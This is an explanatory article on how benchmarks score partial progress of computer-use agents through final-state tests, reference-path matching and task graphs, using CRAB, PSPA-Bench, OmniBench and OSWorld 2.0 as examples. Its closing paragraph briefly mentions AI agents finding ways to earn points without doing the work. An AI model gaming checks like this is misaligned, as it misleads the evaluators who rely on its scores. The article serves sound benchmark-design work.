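# Scoring partial progress of computer-use agents with task graphs and trace alignment

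## Three ways to score an agent's run

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer or phone through its graphical interface, the same windows, buttons and text boxes a person uses. It receives an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to text Jane that the user will be there, then clicks, types and scrolls until it determines that the task is finished. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. Most benchmarks mark the whole task as passed or failed. A finer method splits the task into small steps, arranges them in a graph, and gives the agent credit for the steps it completed.

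The agent runs in a loop. According to OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, a developer's program sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions. The program carries them out in order and sends back a new screenshot, repeating this until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a similar loop and gives its main advantage as letting the agent work in applications that weren't built for automation. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used desktop benchmark, gives agents the full keyboard and mouse, so an action can be a click at a given coordinate, a drag, a scroll or a key combination such as Ctrl+C. It also includes three special actions that let the agent wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible.

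In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, while people completed about 72%. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the same test, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. But on the 108 longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0, where the median is about 1.6 hours, the same model in its best configuration finished only 20.6%. So unfinished runs are now concentrated in long tasks, where an agent can get a great deal right before it goes wrong.

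### What a trace contains

The record of a run is its trace. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, write it as an alternating sequence:

(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ, oₙ₊₁)

Here aₜ is the t-th action, oₜ is the screen just before it, and oₜ₊₁ is the screen after it, once the display has settled. A run of n actions therefore has n + 1 screens.

Benchmarks differ in what they record during a run. *PSPA-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a smartphone benchmark, defines the trace as the list of actions alone. For each step, *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) saves the action, the screenshot, a text description of every element on the screen, and the name of the application page in the foreground. It also records system facts such as which applications the phone has installed. The choice limits what anyone can check later. "Click at (300, 540)" means little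 without the screenshot, and a screenshot of a document may not show whether the agent saved the document.

### Testing the final state

The simplest way to score a run is to ignore the trace and inspect the machine afterwards. Each of OSWorld's 369 tasks has its own script, which fetches and tests files, settings or browser data after the agent stops. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's cookie data to confirm that they are gone. Writing these scripts takes a lot of work, and Xie and colleagues needed 134 different evaluation functions to cover all the tasks.

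In *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) do the same for 116 phone tasks. Their program checks whether the agent texted Jane by searching the phone's message database for the right number and words. They prefer the database to the screen because an app redesign is less likely to break the test.

An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes in full. The advantage of this measure is that any route to completion counts. The agent can use a menu or a keyboard shortcut, or get lost and recover, and the checking script returns the same result.

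The drawback is that the script also returns the same answer for very different failures. *CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with tasks on a desktop computer, a phone or both, gives an example in which two agents have to install a new application. One downloads the installer but fails during the installation, while the other never looks for the installer. Neither machine has the application at the end, so both agents score zero.

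Ignoring partial progress hardly matters on a two-minute task, but it matters more as tasks get longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* with an average of 9.2 sub-goals (intermediate results), each of which depends on earlier ones. They point out that an agent that fails at the first sub-goal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero under pass/fail, since neither produces the finished file. *OSWorld 2.0*, from the developers of the original OSWorld, keeps full completion as its primary measure but adds partial credit, because pass/fail gives the same score to an agent that got nowhere and one that missed only a final verification step.

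A test also cannot rank agents if nearly all of them fail it. *AndroidLens* (2025) counts a task as a success only if the agent gets the entire process right. Almost every agent scored close to zero on complex tasks under this rule, so the benchmark also reports the average share of milestones completed.

"Pass or fail" is a slight simplification. OSWorld's reward rule allows a decimal below 1 for a partly achieved goal, and AndroidWorld has composite tasks that give half a point for each half. An agent told to turn on Wi-Fi and open an application gets 0.5 if it only turns on Wi-Fi. But these fractions still depend on the machine's final state, so the first of CRAB's two agents would get partial credit only if someone had included a test for a downloaded installer.

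### Comparing actions with a reference path

An older approach compares the agent's actions with a reference path, which software creates by recording each action as a person performs the task once. The strictest version compares the two sequences position by position.

Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, the paper that introduced the AndroidArena benchmark, tried to loosen this comparison. They asked annotators to record the shortest sequence of actions that completes each task. Their own illustration uses letters, with each letter standing for a type of action:

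- Reference path: A B C D E F G
- Agent's run: A X Y B U V W E F F F G Z

Position by position, only the first letter agrees, which is a harsh mark for an agent that found its way back after each detour. Xing and colleagues instead find the longest common subsequence: the longest series of actions that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is A B E F G. Their task completion ratio is then k/L, where L is the length of the reference path and k is the place in that path of the last matched action. G is the seventh action of seven, so the run scores 7/7, a full mark. (A separate measure of efficiency divides the length of the reference by the length of the run, here 7/13, and so picks up the wandering.)

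The agent gets full marks even though it never performed C or D, because the ratio measures how far along the reference it got and deducts nothing for skipped actions. Counting matched actions would give 5/7 instead. Which score is fairer depends on whether the task required C and D, and a list of actions alone doesn't show that.

The more serious problem is good routes that the annotator didn't take. The LlamaTouch paper gives the example of reserving a rental car in Los Angeles for the first week of June, at no more than $60 a day, on the travel app Expedia. The user can set the task's three filters in any order, so there are six equally good routes, and the reference path contains only one of them.

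AndroidArena's ratio can give the same faultless run different scores. Suppose the task ends with the filters, the recording is "search, filter 1, filter 2, filter 3", and the agent sets the filters in reverse order. The longest common subsequence then has only two actions, the search and any one of the filters. The definition doesn't specify which filter to match, so k can be 2, 3 or 4, and the score can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If a final "reserve" action is added to both lists, the last match is the last action of the recording, and the score is 1 regardless of what happened in between.

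Xing and colleagues' results show signs of this problem. On tasks within a single application, an agent built on GPT-4 had an average ratio of 0.689 but a success rate of 0.759. If every successful run had earned a full ratio, the average would have been at least 0.759, so some successful runs must have lost marks. Alternative routes are probably the reason, though perhaps not the only one, because GPT-4 judged success by reading the traces and may have passed some runs that it shouldn't have. Xing and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the two measures and take it as support for GPT-4's verdicts, but two measures can correlate this strongly and still have different averages.

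LlamaTouch gives the most direct count of successful runs that matching against a reference path fails to recognise. Human reviewers examined the runs of four agents and accepted 121 as successful. Exact step-by-step matching recognised none of these. A more lenient rule, which passes a run if it contains the whole reference path in the right order, recognised one.

Over all runs, both rules still agreed with the human reviewers about 94% of the time, because the agents failed about 94% of the tasks and a rule that fails every run would agree just as often. A scoring method can therefore have high accuracy on weak agents even if it can't recognize a successful run.

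Unfamiliar routes explain only some of those misses. The matching also required identical details, so an agent that searched the app store for "Excel" could lose the match to a recording of "Microsoft Excel", although both searches bring up the same application. The rules were also all-or-nothing, whereas AndroidArena's ratio would have given many of the runs some credit. Even so, recognising only one success out of 121 is a very poor result. Rawles and colleagues also argue that comparison with a human demonstration can mislead, because agents take different paths and correct their own mistakes, and applications behave unpredictably.

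### Counting sub-goals on a graph

Unlike a reference path, a graph can express "these three steps, in any order". A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines joining some of them. In a directed graph, the lines are arrows. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a directed graph in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

In this kind of task graph, the nodes are sub-goals, and an arrow from one node to another usually means that the first has to come before the second. The graph can't contain cycles, because the task would be impossible if two steps each had to wait for the other. If no chain of arrows connects two nodes, the agent may complete them in either order.

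In the rental car task, the search node has arrows to three filter nodes, and each of these has an arrow to the reservation node. These five nodes and six arrows cover all six routes. With ten filters, the graph would need twelve nodes and twenty arrows, while a list of reference paths would need 3,628,800 entries.

CRAB scores its tasks on graphs of this type. Its basic measure is the completion ratio, which is the number of completed nodes divided by the total number in the graph, averaged over tasks. (AndroidArena's task completion ratio has a similar name but measures a position along a path.) If the installation task had four nodes, such as finding the installer, downloading it, running it and having the application in place, the first of the two agents would score 2/4 and the second 0. A run succeeds when every node is complete, so the success rate is the share of runs that score 1.

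In *What Limits Virtual Agent Application?*, Bu, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly divide benchmarks into result-based, trajectory-based and graph-based ones, and credit graphs with handling both multiple valid routes and partial progress. Graphs make both possible, but whether a given benchmark achieves them depends on how its designers define a step and how they check that the agent completed it.

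Practice on the first question varies widely. CRAB averages 4.2 checks per task and OSWorld-Pro 9.2 sub-goals, while OSWorld 2.0, which tests a list of conditions without arrows, averages 27.25. PSPA-Bench divides tasks into the smallest actions on the interface. The tasks differ too, but much of the choice is up to whoever writes the steps, and that choice affects the scores. Adding "open the browser" to the installation graph raises the first agent's score from 2/4 to 3/5. If the second agent happened to open a browser for an unrelated reason, its score would rise from 0 to 1/5.

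A program can sometimes check whether the agent completed a step by testing the machine directly, as CRAB's does after every action. For example, a program can easily check for a downloaded installer file. Other steps leave the machine in the same state as before. A task may require the agent only to open a menu, read the options and close it again. The only evidence of such a step is in the trace, which must be interpreted by a person or, in PSPA-Bench and OSWorld-Pro, a language model.

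## How a task is written as a graph

PSPA-Bench and CRAB both represent a task as a directed acyclic graph, but the arrows mean different things. When the graph forks, the agent can choose between branches in PSPA-Bench but has to complete both in CRAB. The same run on the same graph could therefore count as complete in PSPA-Bench and incomplete in CRAB.

### Choosing a route in PSPA-Bench

Nie and colleagues represent a task as a task decomposition graph G = (U, E), where U is the set of nodes and E is the set of arrows. Each node is a unit instruction, the smallest step in the graph, such as "enter the search page". An arrow from one node to another means the agent performs the second after the first. Any path from a starting node (one with no incoming arrows) to an end node (one with no outgoing arrows) is a valid way to complete the task.

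In their dining scenario, a user wants to find a restaurant with a certain cuisine and price range in an app and see which dishes it recommends:

```
                  open app
                     ↓
             enter search page
              ↓             ↓
  (A) set search        (B) set restaurant type
      conditions                ↓
              ↓             set filters
              ↓             ↓
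             select restaurant
                     ↓
           open restaurant's page
                     ↓
          check recommended dishes
```

On route A, the agent searches directly with keywords. On route B, it searches for a type of restaurant and then sets filters such as price or distance. The graph has eight nodes. Route A passes through six of them and route B through seven, so the agent never has to complete all eight.

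PSPA-Bench tests whether agents adapt to a particular person, so Nie and colleagues also sort the nodes into two types. Fixed nodes are the same for every user, while flexible nodes depend on the user's preferences. The flexible nodes become blanks in a written template, such as the cuisine and the price range, and a program fills them in from one of 100 invented user profiles. Hand-drawn graphs for ten everyday scenarios produced 12,855 different instructions. The templates also vary in length. The shortest dining instructions end with the search, longer ones end on the restaurant's page, and only the longest include finding the recommended dishes.

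The labels are not applied as consistently as this definition suggests. Nie and colleagues give launching the app as an example of a fixed step in their main text, but mark "open app" as flexible in their dining checklist. Their appendix also defines the labels differently: a fixed step is mandatory with no alternatives, and a flexible one either allows several approaches or depends on preferences. PSPA-Bench measures personalization by reporting a separate completion figure for the flexible nodes. In Route A, these are opening the app, setting the search conditions and selecting a restaurant, so an agent that only opens the app has completed a third of the steps counted as personal. The label may reflect that the choice of app varies between users, but the dining templates name the app in the instruction, so the agent can open it without inferring anything about the user.

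### Completing every node in CRAB

In CRAB, Xu and colleagues use checkpoints as nodes. A checkpoint is a condition on the machine's state that a program can test, and an arrow from one checkpoint to another means that the first is a prerequisite for the second. After each of the agent's actions, the program tests only the active checkpoints, which are those whose prerequisites, if any, it has already confirmed.

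Under these rules, an agent that took route A through the dining graph all the way to the recommended dishes would score 3/8, even though it did everything the user asked. The program would confirm that the agent opened the app, entered the search page and set the search conditions. But "select restaurant" has incoming arrows from both routes, and the agent never set the filters on route B, so "select restaurant" and the two checkpoints after it would never become active.

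In CRAB, Xu and colleagues handle alternative routes by choosing checkpoints that every good route passes through. In a file-editing task, they check that the agent edited and saved the file, whether it used a text editor or typed commands. A careful designer would do the same for the dining task, perhaps by replacing the three nodes on routes A and B with one checkpoint that tests whether the screen lists restaurants matching the user's conditions.

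This solution has two drawbacks. An agent that sets the restaurant type but not the filters no longer gets credit for the half it completed. The routes also have to lead to the same state, and the program has to be able to detect it. If the user would accept either a text message or an email to Jane, there is no such state, so the "or" has to go inside the checking program and doesn't appear in the graph.

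PSPA-Bench's graphs have the opposite weakness, because they need many nodes when steps can be done in any order. In the car rental task, CRAB needs only one node for each of the three filters. But if every path is a complete run, each path has to contain all three filters in one of six orders. The designer can't draw arrows in both directions between two filters, since that would create a cycle. Writing out the six orders separately takes 18 filter nodes. Two copies of the same filter can be merged if the same filters remain to be set after them, which reduces the total to 12. With ten filters, even the merged version needs 5,120 filter nodes, while CRAB needs ten.

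In practice, PSPA-Bench may accept orders that its graphs don't allow, because its matching formula counts the completed nodes on a path without checking their order. A designer could draw the filters in one arbitrary order and hope that the language model judging the run ignores it. Drawing them as parallel branches, as in CRAB, would be worse. Nie and colleagues use a language model to turn each graph into a checklist, and they prompt it to list parallel steps that lead to the same next step as alternative paths. The judge then accepts any one of those paths, so an agent that set only the price filter would get credit for all three filters.

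### Notations that allow both

The simplest remedy is to label the places where arrows meet. *MobiAgent* (2025), a framework for building and testing phone agents, uses two kinds of join. An AND join requires the agent to have completed every preceding milestone, while an OR join requires at least one. "Select restaurant" would be an OR join and the car reservation an AND join, and a single graph can contain both.

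*DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that use software tools, instead has a language model write more than one complete graph for a task when there are real alternatives. Under its prompt, the model should add an arrow between two steps only if they must happen in that order. Separate graphs are easy to read, but their number grows quickly. A task with two options at each of three points needs eight graphs to cover every combination, whereas a single graph could cover them with three OR joins.

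The phone benchmark *AndroidLens* uses a list of milestones, some of which form unordered groups. This is enough for the three filters, but it can't exactly describe two independent chains, such as downloading a file and then renaming it, and creating a calendar event and then inviting a colleague. If all four steps form one group, the list no longer requires the download to come before the renaming. If the download and the event form one group and the other two steps form the next, the agent has to create the event before it can rename the file. *AndroidLens* argues that free ordering usually affects only a few of a task's milestones, in which case this limitation rarely matters.

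The list of conditions in *OSWorld 2.0* has no arrows, so it accepts different routes without listing them, but it doesn't show how the steps relate. This matters little in an ordinary grading rubric because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the items are typically independent. When sub-goals build on each other, arrows help show which missing step blocked the rest.

### Drawing graphs by hand or from templates

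Domain experts drew PSPA-Bench's graphs by hand. Nie and colleagues say this ensures quality but may leave out some variations of a task, and they suggest automating the work in future. A missing route is a serious fault in this type of graph, because an agent that takes it can lose credit for valid steps. Expert time is also expensive, although the templates spread the cost of each graph over many instructions.

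CRAB divides the work differently, by building large tasks out of small reusable ones. Xu and colleagues wrote 36 subtask templates, 17 for an Android phone and 19 for a Linux desktop. Each template consists of a sentence with blanks, the type of input it needs and the type of output it produces. For example, a template for downloading a file takes a web address and produces the file's contents. If one subtask's output has the same type as another's input, the output can be used as that input, and an arrow can join the two subtasks.

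Each template also comes with a small graph of one to four checkpoints, which at least two experts verified. When two subtasks join, their checkpoint graphs join too, so the combined task needs no new tests. Xu and colleagues produced 104 of CRAB's 120 tasks this way. They made the other 16 by hand to include more complex scenarios that the templates couldn't easily describe. GPT-4 drafted the instructions for the combined tasks, and people revised them.

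Matching types show only that one step *could* use the result of another, not that a user would ever want the two together. This method also misses dependencies where one step doesn't pass a result to the other. For example, an agent may have to log in before it can post a comment, but the software won't draw that arrow unless someone has listed "logged in" as a type of output.

### Having models write the subtasks

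OmniBench, the benchmark from Bu and colleagues, joins subtasks in the same way but has models write the subtasks. A model explores 49 desktop applications and proposes subtasks, choosing their inputs and outputs from a fixed list of resources. One subtask is to open a given spreadsheet, select all the data and copy it. Its input is a file path, and its outputs are an open spreadsheet and a table on the clipboard. Any subtask that needs a table on the clipboard can follow it. Bu and colleagues generated 36,076 tasks from 255 subtasks.

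They added three checks to keep the quality up:

- **Cross-verification.** One model performs a subtask while another writes a program to test whether it was done. Both revise their work over several rounds, using feedback from the previous one. Bu and colleagues then try the program on three runs from other tasks, to make sure that it doesn't simply pass everything.
- **Grouping by intent.** Before joining subtasks, the system collects those that serve a common goal, such as making a presentation to introduce Emily. This is meant to prevent pointless tasks like opening a food delivery app and immediately closing it.
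- **Consistency.** GPT-4o writes an instruction for the finished graph. It then has to work out the dependencies from the instruction alone, and if they don't match the graph, it rewrites the instruction.

To see how much each check contributed, Bu and colleagues switched them off in turn, sampled 400 task graphs for each version, and had three trained annotators judge whether the tasks were acceptable.

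| Checks used | Tasks that annotators accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 41.2% |
| All except cross-verification | 61.2% |
| All except grouping by intent | 82.7% |
| All except consistency | 86.5% |
| All three | 90.7% |

Cross-verification makes by far the largest difference, almost 30 percentage points. So the main difficulty seems to be getting each subtask and its test to work, more than combining subtasks sensibly.

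Annotators accepted 90.7% of the tasks they sampled, which is impressive for tasks that models wrote. If the sample is representative, though, more than 3,000 of the 36,076 tasks have something wrong with them. That may be tolerable in training data, which is one way Bu and colleagues use the collection. For the tasks that test agents, they had annotators filter the data again.

The rate also covers the task as a whole, so it doesn't show how often an arrow is missing or unnecessary. The consistency check can't find such errors either. If the graph wrongly requires the agent to center a column before renaming the file, an instruction that matches the graph will include that order too, and the check will pass.

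### Merging recordings of people

Another way to find the valid routes is to record several people, or one person several times, and merge the recordings. The nodes of the merged graph are screens, and the arrows are the actions that lead from one screen to the next.

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 249 smartphone requests from 28 older adults in China. The researchers built graphs for 119 of these, in apps such as those for payment, shopping and ride-hailing, where a live test would involve private accounts and unstable conditions. Annotators carried out each task on a real phone, and the researchers collected several valid runs per task. Software then compared the screens by layout, characteristic text and application, and merged those that matched. An agent follows the graph by taking actions that match the recorded ones, with a tolerance of 50 pixels for a tap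 and some leeway for typed text.

Merging can produce more routes than anyone recorded. If two recordings share one screen in the middle, each beginning can join either ending, which gives four routes. But some of the new routes may not complete the task. Suppose one annotator sets a price filter before searching for restaurants and another sets it afterwards. If the software treats their pages of search results as the same screen, an agent can follow the second annotator up to that page and the first annotator from there on, and never set the filter. Screens should therefore count as the same only if they match in everything that affects the rest of the task.

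*MobiFlow* (2026) uses the same approach for 240 tasks in 20 popular phone apps, and its figures show why this is practical. In a survey of 30 leading apps, the average screen had 55.8 interactive elements, but only 1.7 of them were relevant to a given task. Following only the relevant elements to a depth of five actions reduces the number of sequences from about 540 million to about 14. For the task of posting a comment on the social network Weibo, which takes around 15 steps, seven recordings covered every valid route, according to the developers, and the whole job took less than ten minutes, including a manual check. If that is typical, one person could produce graphs for all 240 tasks in about 40 hours.

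The claim that seven recordings covered every route is hard to verify, since a route that nobody thought of won't be in the recordings. *MobiAgent*, which includes an earlier framework also called MobiFlow, acknowledges that scoring against recorded runs can fail an agent that takes an unrecorded route.

ElderBench may show the effect of missing routes. The best agent on the tasks that used merged graphs completed 31.1% of them, while the best agent on the live tasks completed 76.2%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that strict action matching may partly explain the gap, because an agent on a live phone can recover by another path. They also caution that the two sets contain different tasks and apps, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of missing routes.

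### Learning the structure from ordinary work

Annotators for ElderBench and MobiFlow knew which task they were recording. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from recordings of people working normally, with no list of tasks and no marks showing where one task ends and another begins. A model compares the screenshots before and after each click or keystroke to describe what that action did, groups the actions into activities, and assigns each activity to a task. For each task, it then builds one structure for the goals and sub-goals and another for the order of the steps, and combines them into a single tree.

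To test how well the method tells tasks apart, Jiang and colleagues took between 2 and 15 recorded work sessions, cut each into two to four pieces and shuffled the pieces together. The method's grouping of the activities matched the real one almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.974 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give.

It is less good at describing the steps. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, accepted 74.9% of its step descriptions, compared with 30.3% for an existing method that summarizes workflows. With Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, the figures were 87.8% and 68.6%. The new method therefore leads by about 45 percentage points with one judge and 19 with the other. Even Claude Sonnet 5 rejected about one description in eight, so a person would need to correct the result before using it to score agents.

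A bigger problem for scoring is that a recording shows only what a person did, not what else they could have done. Jiang and colleagues therefore include only sequences and loops in their models, not choices. A recording of someone who took route A in the dining task would produce a chain of six steps without route B. Combining models from several people's recordings might recover the missing branch, much as merging screens does.

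The loops are an advantage, though, because they can represent a task with no set number of steps, such as "keep fixing the page until it passes the test." An acyclic graph like CRAB's can't contain loops, so its designer would have to use a single node for the final result or guess how many rounds of fixing to include.

### How finely to divide the steps

Even with PSPA-Bench's minimal actions, the designer has some choice about how much to put in each node. "Set filters" can include a price, a distance and other conditions, each with its own taps. In a different part of its system, *MobiAgent* divides a search into tapping the search bar, typing the query and tapping the search button. An equally careful expert could have replaced "set search conditions" on route A with those three nodes.

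Suppose that an agent opens the app, enters the search page, performs the keyword search and then stops. Its score, with every node counting equally, depends on how the expert divided the route:

| Version of route A | Nodes completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Search divided into three nodes | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Checking the dishes divided into three nodes | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |

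The agent did the same thing each time. Dividing the search into smaller steps raises the search's share of the score from one sixth to three eighths, and dividing a step that the agent never reached lowers the agent's score. The choice of route also changes the score. An agent that has just finished setting its conditions has three steps left on either route, but it scores 3/6 on route A and 4/7 on route B.

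On a single chain of steps, splitting a node can't put a weaker run ahead of a stronger one, because the agent that got further has also completed every node the other has. This isn't true of averages over several tasks. Suppose one agent completes three of the six nodes on route A of the dining task and two of six in another task, while a second agent does the reverse. Both average 41.7%. If the expert then splits the dining task's search node into three, and only the first agent completed the search, the averages become 47.9% and 37.5%, a gap of about ten points caused only by how the expert wrote down the search.

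*Grana* (2026) estimates a robot's progress from camera images, measuring it against a list of subtasks that the user supplies. Each subtask counts for an equal share of the score. The system also gives credit within a subtask, so a robot halfway through the seventh of nine scores 6.5/9. This makes the score rise more smoothly, but the score still depends on which subtasks the user chose.

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent for graphical interfaces, typically uses three to six hand-written sub-goals per task to balance precision against annotation cost. Each sub-goal is worth 33 percentage points if a task has three, and about 17 if it has six. The difference between two agents' scores on one task could easily be a single sub-goal.

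A written rule would at least make the choice less arbitrary. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a paper on evaluating long tasks, proposes defining each stage by a condition for accepting it, such as passing a set of tests, rather than by a fixed number of turns or tool calls. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle the case of the search, where the active search bar, the typed query and the page of results could each be an acceptance condition.

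*EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, uses a stricter rule, under which requirements that define a single outcome form one subtask. Going to a hospital, finding a particular character and getting information from them counts as one subtask, because the information is the outcome. Under this rule, the dining task might have only two nodes, one for finding a suitable restaurant and one for viewing its recommended dishes. People would have much less reason to disagree about how to divide the search, but the agent that stopped at the search results would score zero, as it does under pass/fail.

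## Testing checkpoints against the machine's state

The most direct way to determine which steps of a task the agent completed is to check the machine's current state. Each step the designer defined is a node in the task graph, with its own small program that reads this state and returns true or false. The program doesn't look at the agent's clicks.

### How CRAB runs its tests

After each of the agent's actions, CRAB's evaluator program tests only the active checkpoints. At the start, these are the ones without prerequisites. When a checkpoint passes, the evaluator immediately tests any others this activates, and continues until no more become active.

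One of CRAB's templates asks the agent to open a file with the text editor vim in a terminal (a window for typed commands), write some text, save it and exit. Its graph is a chain of four tests: the terminal is the current window, vim is running, vim is not running, and the file contains the text. A successful run goes like this:

| What the agent has just done | Tests that return true | Nodes complete |
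|---|---|---|
| Opened the terminal | Terminal is the current window | 1 of 4 |
| Opened the file in vim | Vim is running | 2 of 4 |
| Typed the text | None | 2 of 4 |
| Saved and exited | Vim is not running; file contains the text | 4 of 4 |

The last action completes two nodes because the evaluator tests the file as soon as it confirms that vim is closed. An agent that exits without saving scores 3/4.

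Vim isn't running before the agent starts, so a list of checkpoints without arrows would give an agent that did nothing credit for closing vim. In CRAB's graph, the test for whether vim is closed becomes active only after the evaluator has detected vim running.

The evaluator also has to remember which nodes are complete. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, a node activates only when the test of every prerequisite returns true, apparently in the current state. Read literally, this would make the vim task impossible, since vim would have to be running and not running at the same time. A completed node must therefore stay complete, so an agent can keep credit for a step it later undoes.

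Testing only between actions can also miss a state that doesn't last. If an agent sent all the keystrokes for opening vim, writing the text and exiting as one action, vim would be closed each time the evaluator ran its test. The score would stay at 1/4 even though the file was correct. This was less of a risk for CRAB's agents, which typed text and pressed keys as separate actions. But Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 often combined several low-level operations into one step in *OpenComputer*, their benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications.

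### OmniBench's version

OmniBench (Bu et al.) uses the same procedure but names the stages. A node is Waiting until its prerequisites are complete, Evaluating while the program tests it after every action, and Completed once it passes. If the agent doesn't complete any subtask within N steps, the whole task counts as a failure. This wording doesn't specify whether the count restarts each time the agent completes a subtask, which would make a big difference on long tasks.

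Each node in OmniBench is a whole subtask, so its nodes are larger than CRAB's. The test for a node returns a pass or fail result and a fraction, so the program can record that an agent got halfway through a subtask. The benchmark's main score counts only completed nodes, not these fractions, and gives more weight to later subtasks.

The tests themselves are less independent of the agent's actions than the method suggests. Bu and colleagues wrote 11 basic functions, which report things like the text the agent clicked, the keys it typed and whether a folder exists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then combined these into a test for each subtask. Their published example is for importing a list of tasks from a file, and it makes four checks in order:

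- The agent clicked "More actions".
- The import option appeared on the screen.
- The agent typed the file's location.
- The agent clicked "Open".

An agent that pasted the location, or pressed Enter instead of clicking "Open", could fail this test even after importing the file correctly. If the application rejected the file after the last click, the agent would still pass, because none of the checks tests whether the tasks were imported. The checks are in effect a short reference path, with the same weakness as the longer ones.

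### What the tests read

CRAB has 59 test functions. On the desktop, the simplest ones look up a file's contents, a system setting, a running program or the title of the current window. On the phone, the evaluator exports the screen layout as structured text and checks whether it contains the expected content.

Some results are hard to get directly from the system. To check a slide the agent had to make with certain pictures and words, Xu and colleagues use text recognition to read the words and image matching to find the pictures and compare their positions. For information that changes over time, a script fetches the value from the web at test time and compares it with the agent's result.

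Wei and colleagues instead look for the most reliable source in each application. Their programs can query a browser through its debugging tools, get information about an open document from the office suite LibreOffice, search an application's settings database, or read a saved file. The team built an average of 17.7 such queries per application and used an average of 6.9 checks per task.

A test can give different results depending on whether it reads the screen or the stored data. *VeriCUA* (2026), a method for checking agents' work, treats these as separate views of a task because files and databases can hold effects that the current screen doesn't show. A form can also display the right values before the agent has pressed "Save", when they haven't yet been stored.

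Benchmarks handle unsaved work differently. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface elements, gives credit only once the change has taken effect. If an element has an "Apply" or "Save" button, the agent has to press it, and briefly opening the right menu earns nothing. OpenComputer, by Wei and colleagues, is more lenient. When the agent stops, the benchmark's software tries to save the work in applications where this matters, then runs the checks. An agent that forgot to save could therefore still pass.

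### Typed commands and graphical programs

Because the tests check results, an agent can often earn the same credit by typing commands as by using a graphical program. One CRAB task is to create a folder and copy all the text files from another folder into it. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did this with terminal commands. Gemini 1.5 Pro also tried the graphical file manager, which would have been just as acceptable, but it ran out of steps before completing either of the graph's two nodes.

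Wei and colleagues compared working through the screen with working through commands and scripts on 343 tasks that agents could do either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks through the screen, at 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% with commands and scripts, at 141 seconds per task. A reference path of clicks couldn't have scored this comparison, because the command-line agent doesn't click anything.

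CRAB's tests aren't always this neutral. The first test in the vim task checks for one particular terminal program, but the code editor VS Code, which some of CRAB's other desktop tasks use, also has a terminal. An agent that ran vim there would follow the instruction but fail the first test. The other three tests would never become active, so the agent would score 0/4 even with the correct text in the file. An overly narrow test is more harmful on a graph than on a list, where the agent would lose one point.

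### CRAB's results

Xu and colleagues tested six models, all from 2024, on 120 tasks: 73 on a Linux desktop, 29 on an Android phone and 18 that required both. Each agent had at most 15 turns per task. These are the results for three of the models, each working as a single agent, and for people:

| | Success rate | Completion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.17% | 38.01% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.00% | 15.48% |
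| Claude 3 Opus | 3.33% | 19.60% |
| People | 75.00% | 85.10% |

Newer agents are far better at these tasks, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the two measures. A successful run has a completion ratio of 1, so the table also shows how far the agents got when they failed. GPT-4o completed about 28% of the nodes in its failed tasks, and people completed about 40% in theirs.

The two measures rank Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro in opposite orders. Gemini had the higher success rate, completing six of the 120 tasks (5.00%) to Claude's four (3.33%), but a difference of two tasks is too small to show which was better at finishing them.

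Claude's lead in completion looks more solid. It led on desktop tasks (9.54% against 7.76%), on phone tasks (41.90% against 34.52%) and on tasks that used both (24.50% against 16.14%). It also led when Xu and colleagues split the work between two copies of each model, one to plan and one to act.

But some of that lead may come from small steps, such as opening an app. In one task, the agent has to open the phone's Tasks app, find an instruction to switch the desktop to dark mode, and do so in the desktop's settings. The graph's three nodes check that the Tasks app is open, the settings window is open, and dark mode is on. The Claude agents quickly opened the Tasks app and then failed, while the Gemini agents never managed to open it. The Claude agents therefore scored 1/3 and the Gemini agents 0, although Claude's result would have been no more useful to a user than Gemini's.

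The completion ratio was most useful on the 18 tasks that needed both devices. Claude, Gemini and the open-source models completed none of them, so the success rate couldn't distinguish these agents. When each ran as a single agent, their completion ratios ranged from 9.07% to 24.50%.

The two measures also rank models differently in OpenComputer, which scores runs by the share of checks passed, but here the success rate is more informative. EvoCUA-8B had a slightly higher average score than Gemini 3 Flash (38.1% against 37.0%), while Gemini, the larger model, completed 16.4% of the 1,000 tasks and EvoCUA completed 10.9%, a difference of about 55 tasks. So when the two measures disagree, either one can be more informative.

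### The cost of writing tests

Someone has to write a test for every checkpoint. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes doing this manually for each new task by working out where the input files are, which processing steps matter and what the agent should deliver, and then defining three to five checkpoints. CRAB's reusable templates avoid much of this work.

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have about 2,900 checkpoints in total. For each task, a coding agent drafted tests, two people did the task to check that the scoring made sense, and several AI agents then attempted it. The annotators used those attempts to find valid solutions they hadn't expected and ways to earn points without doing the work.

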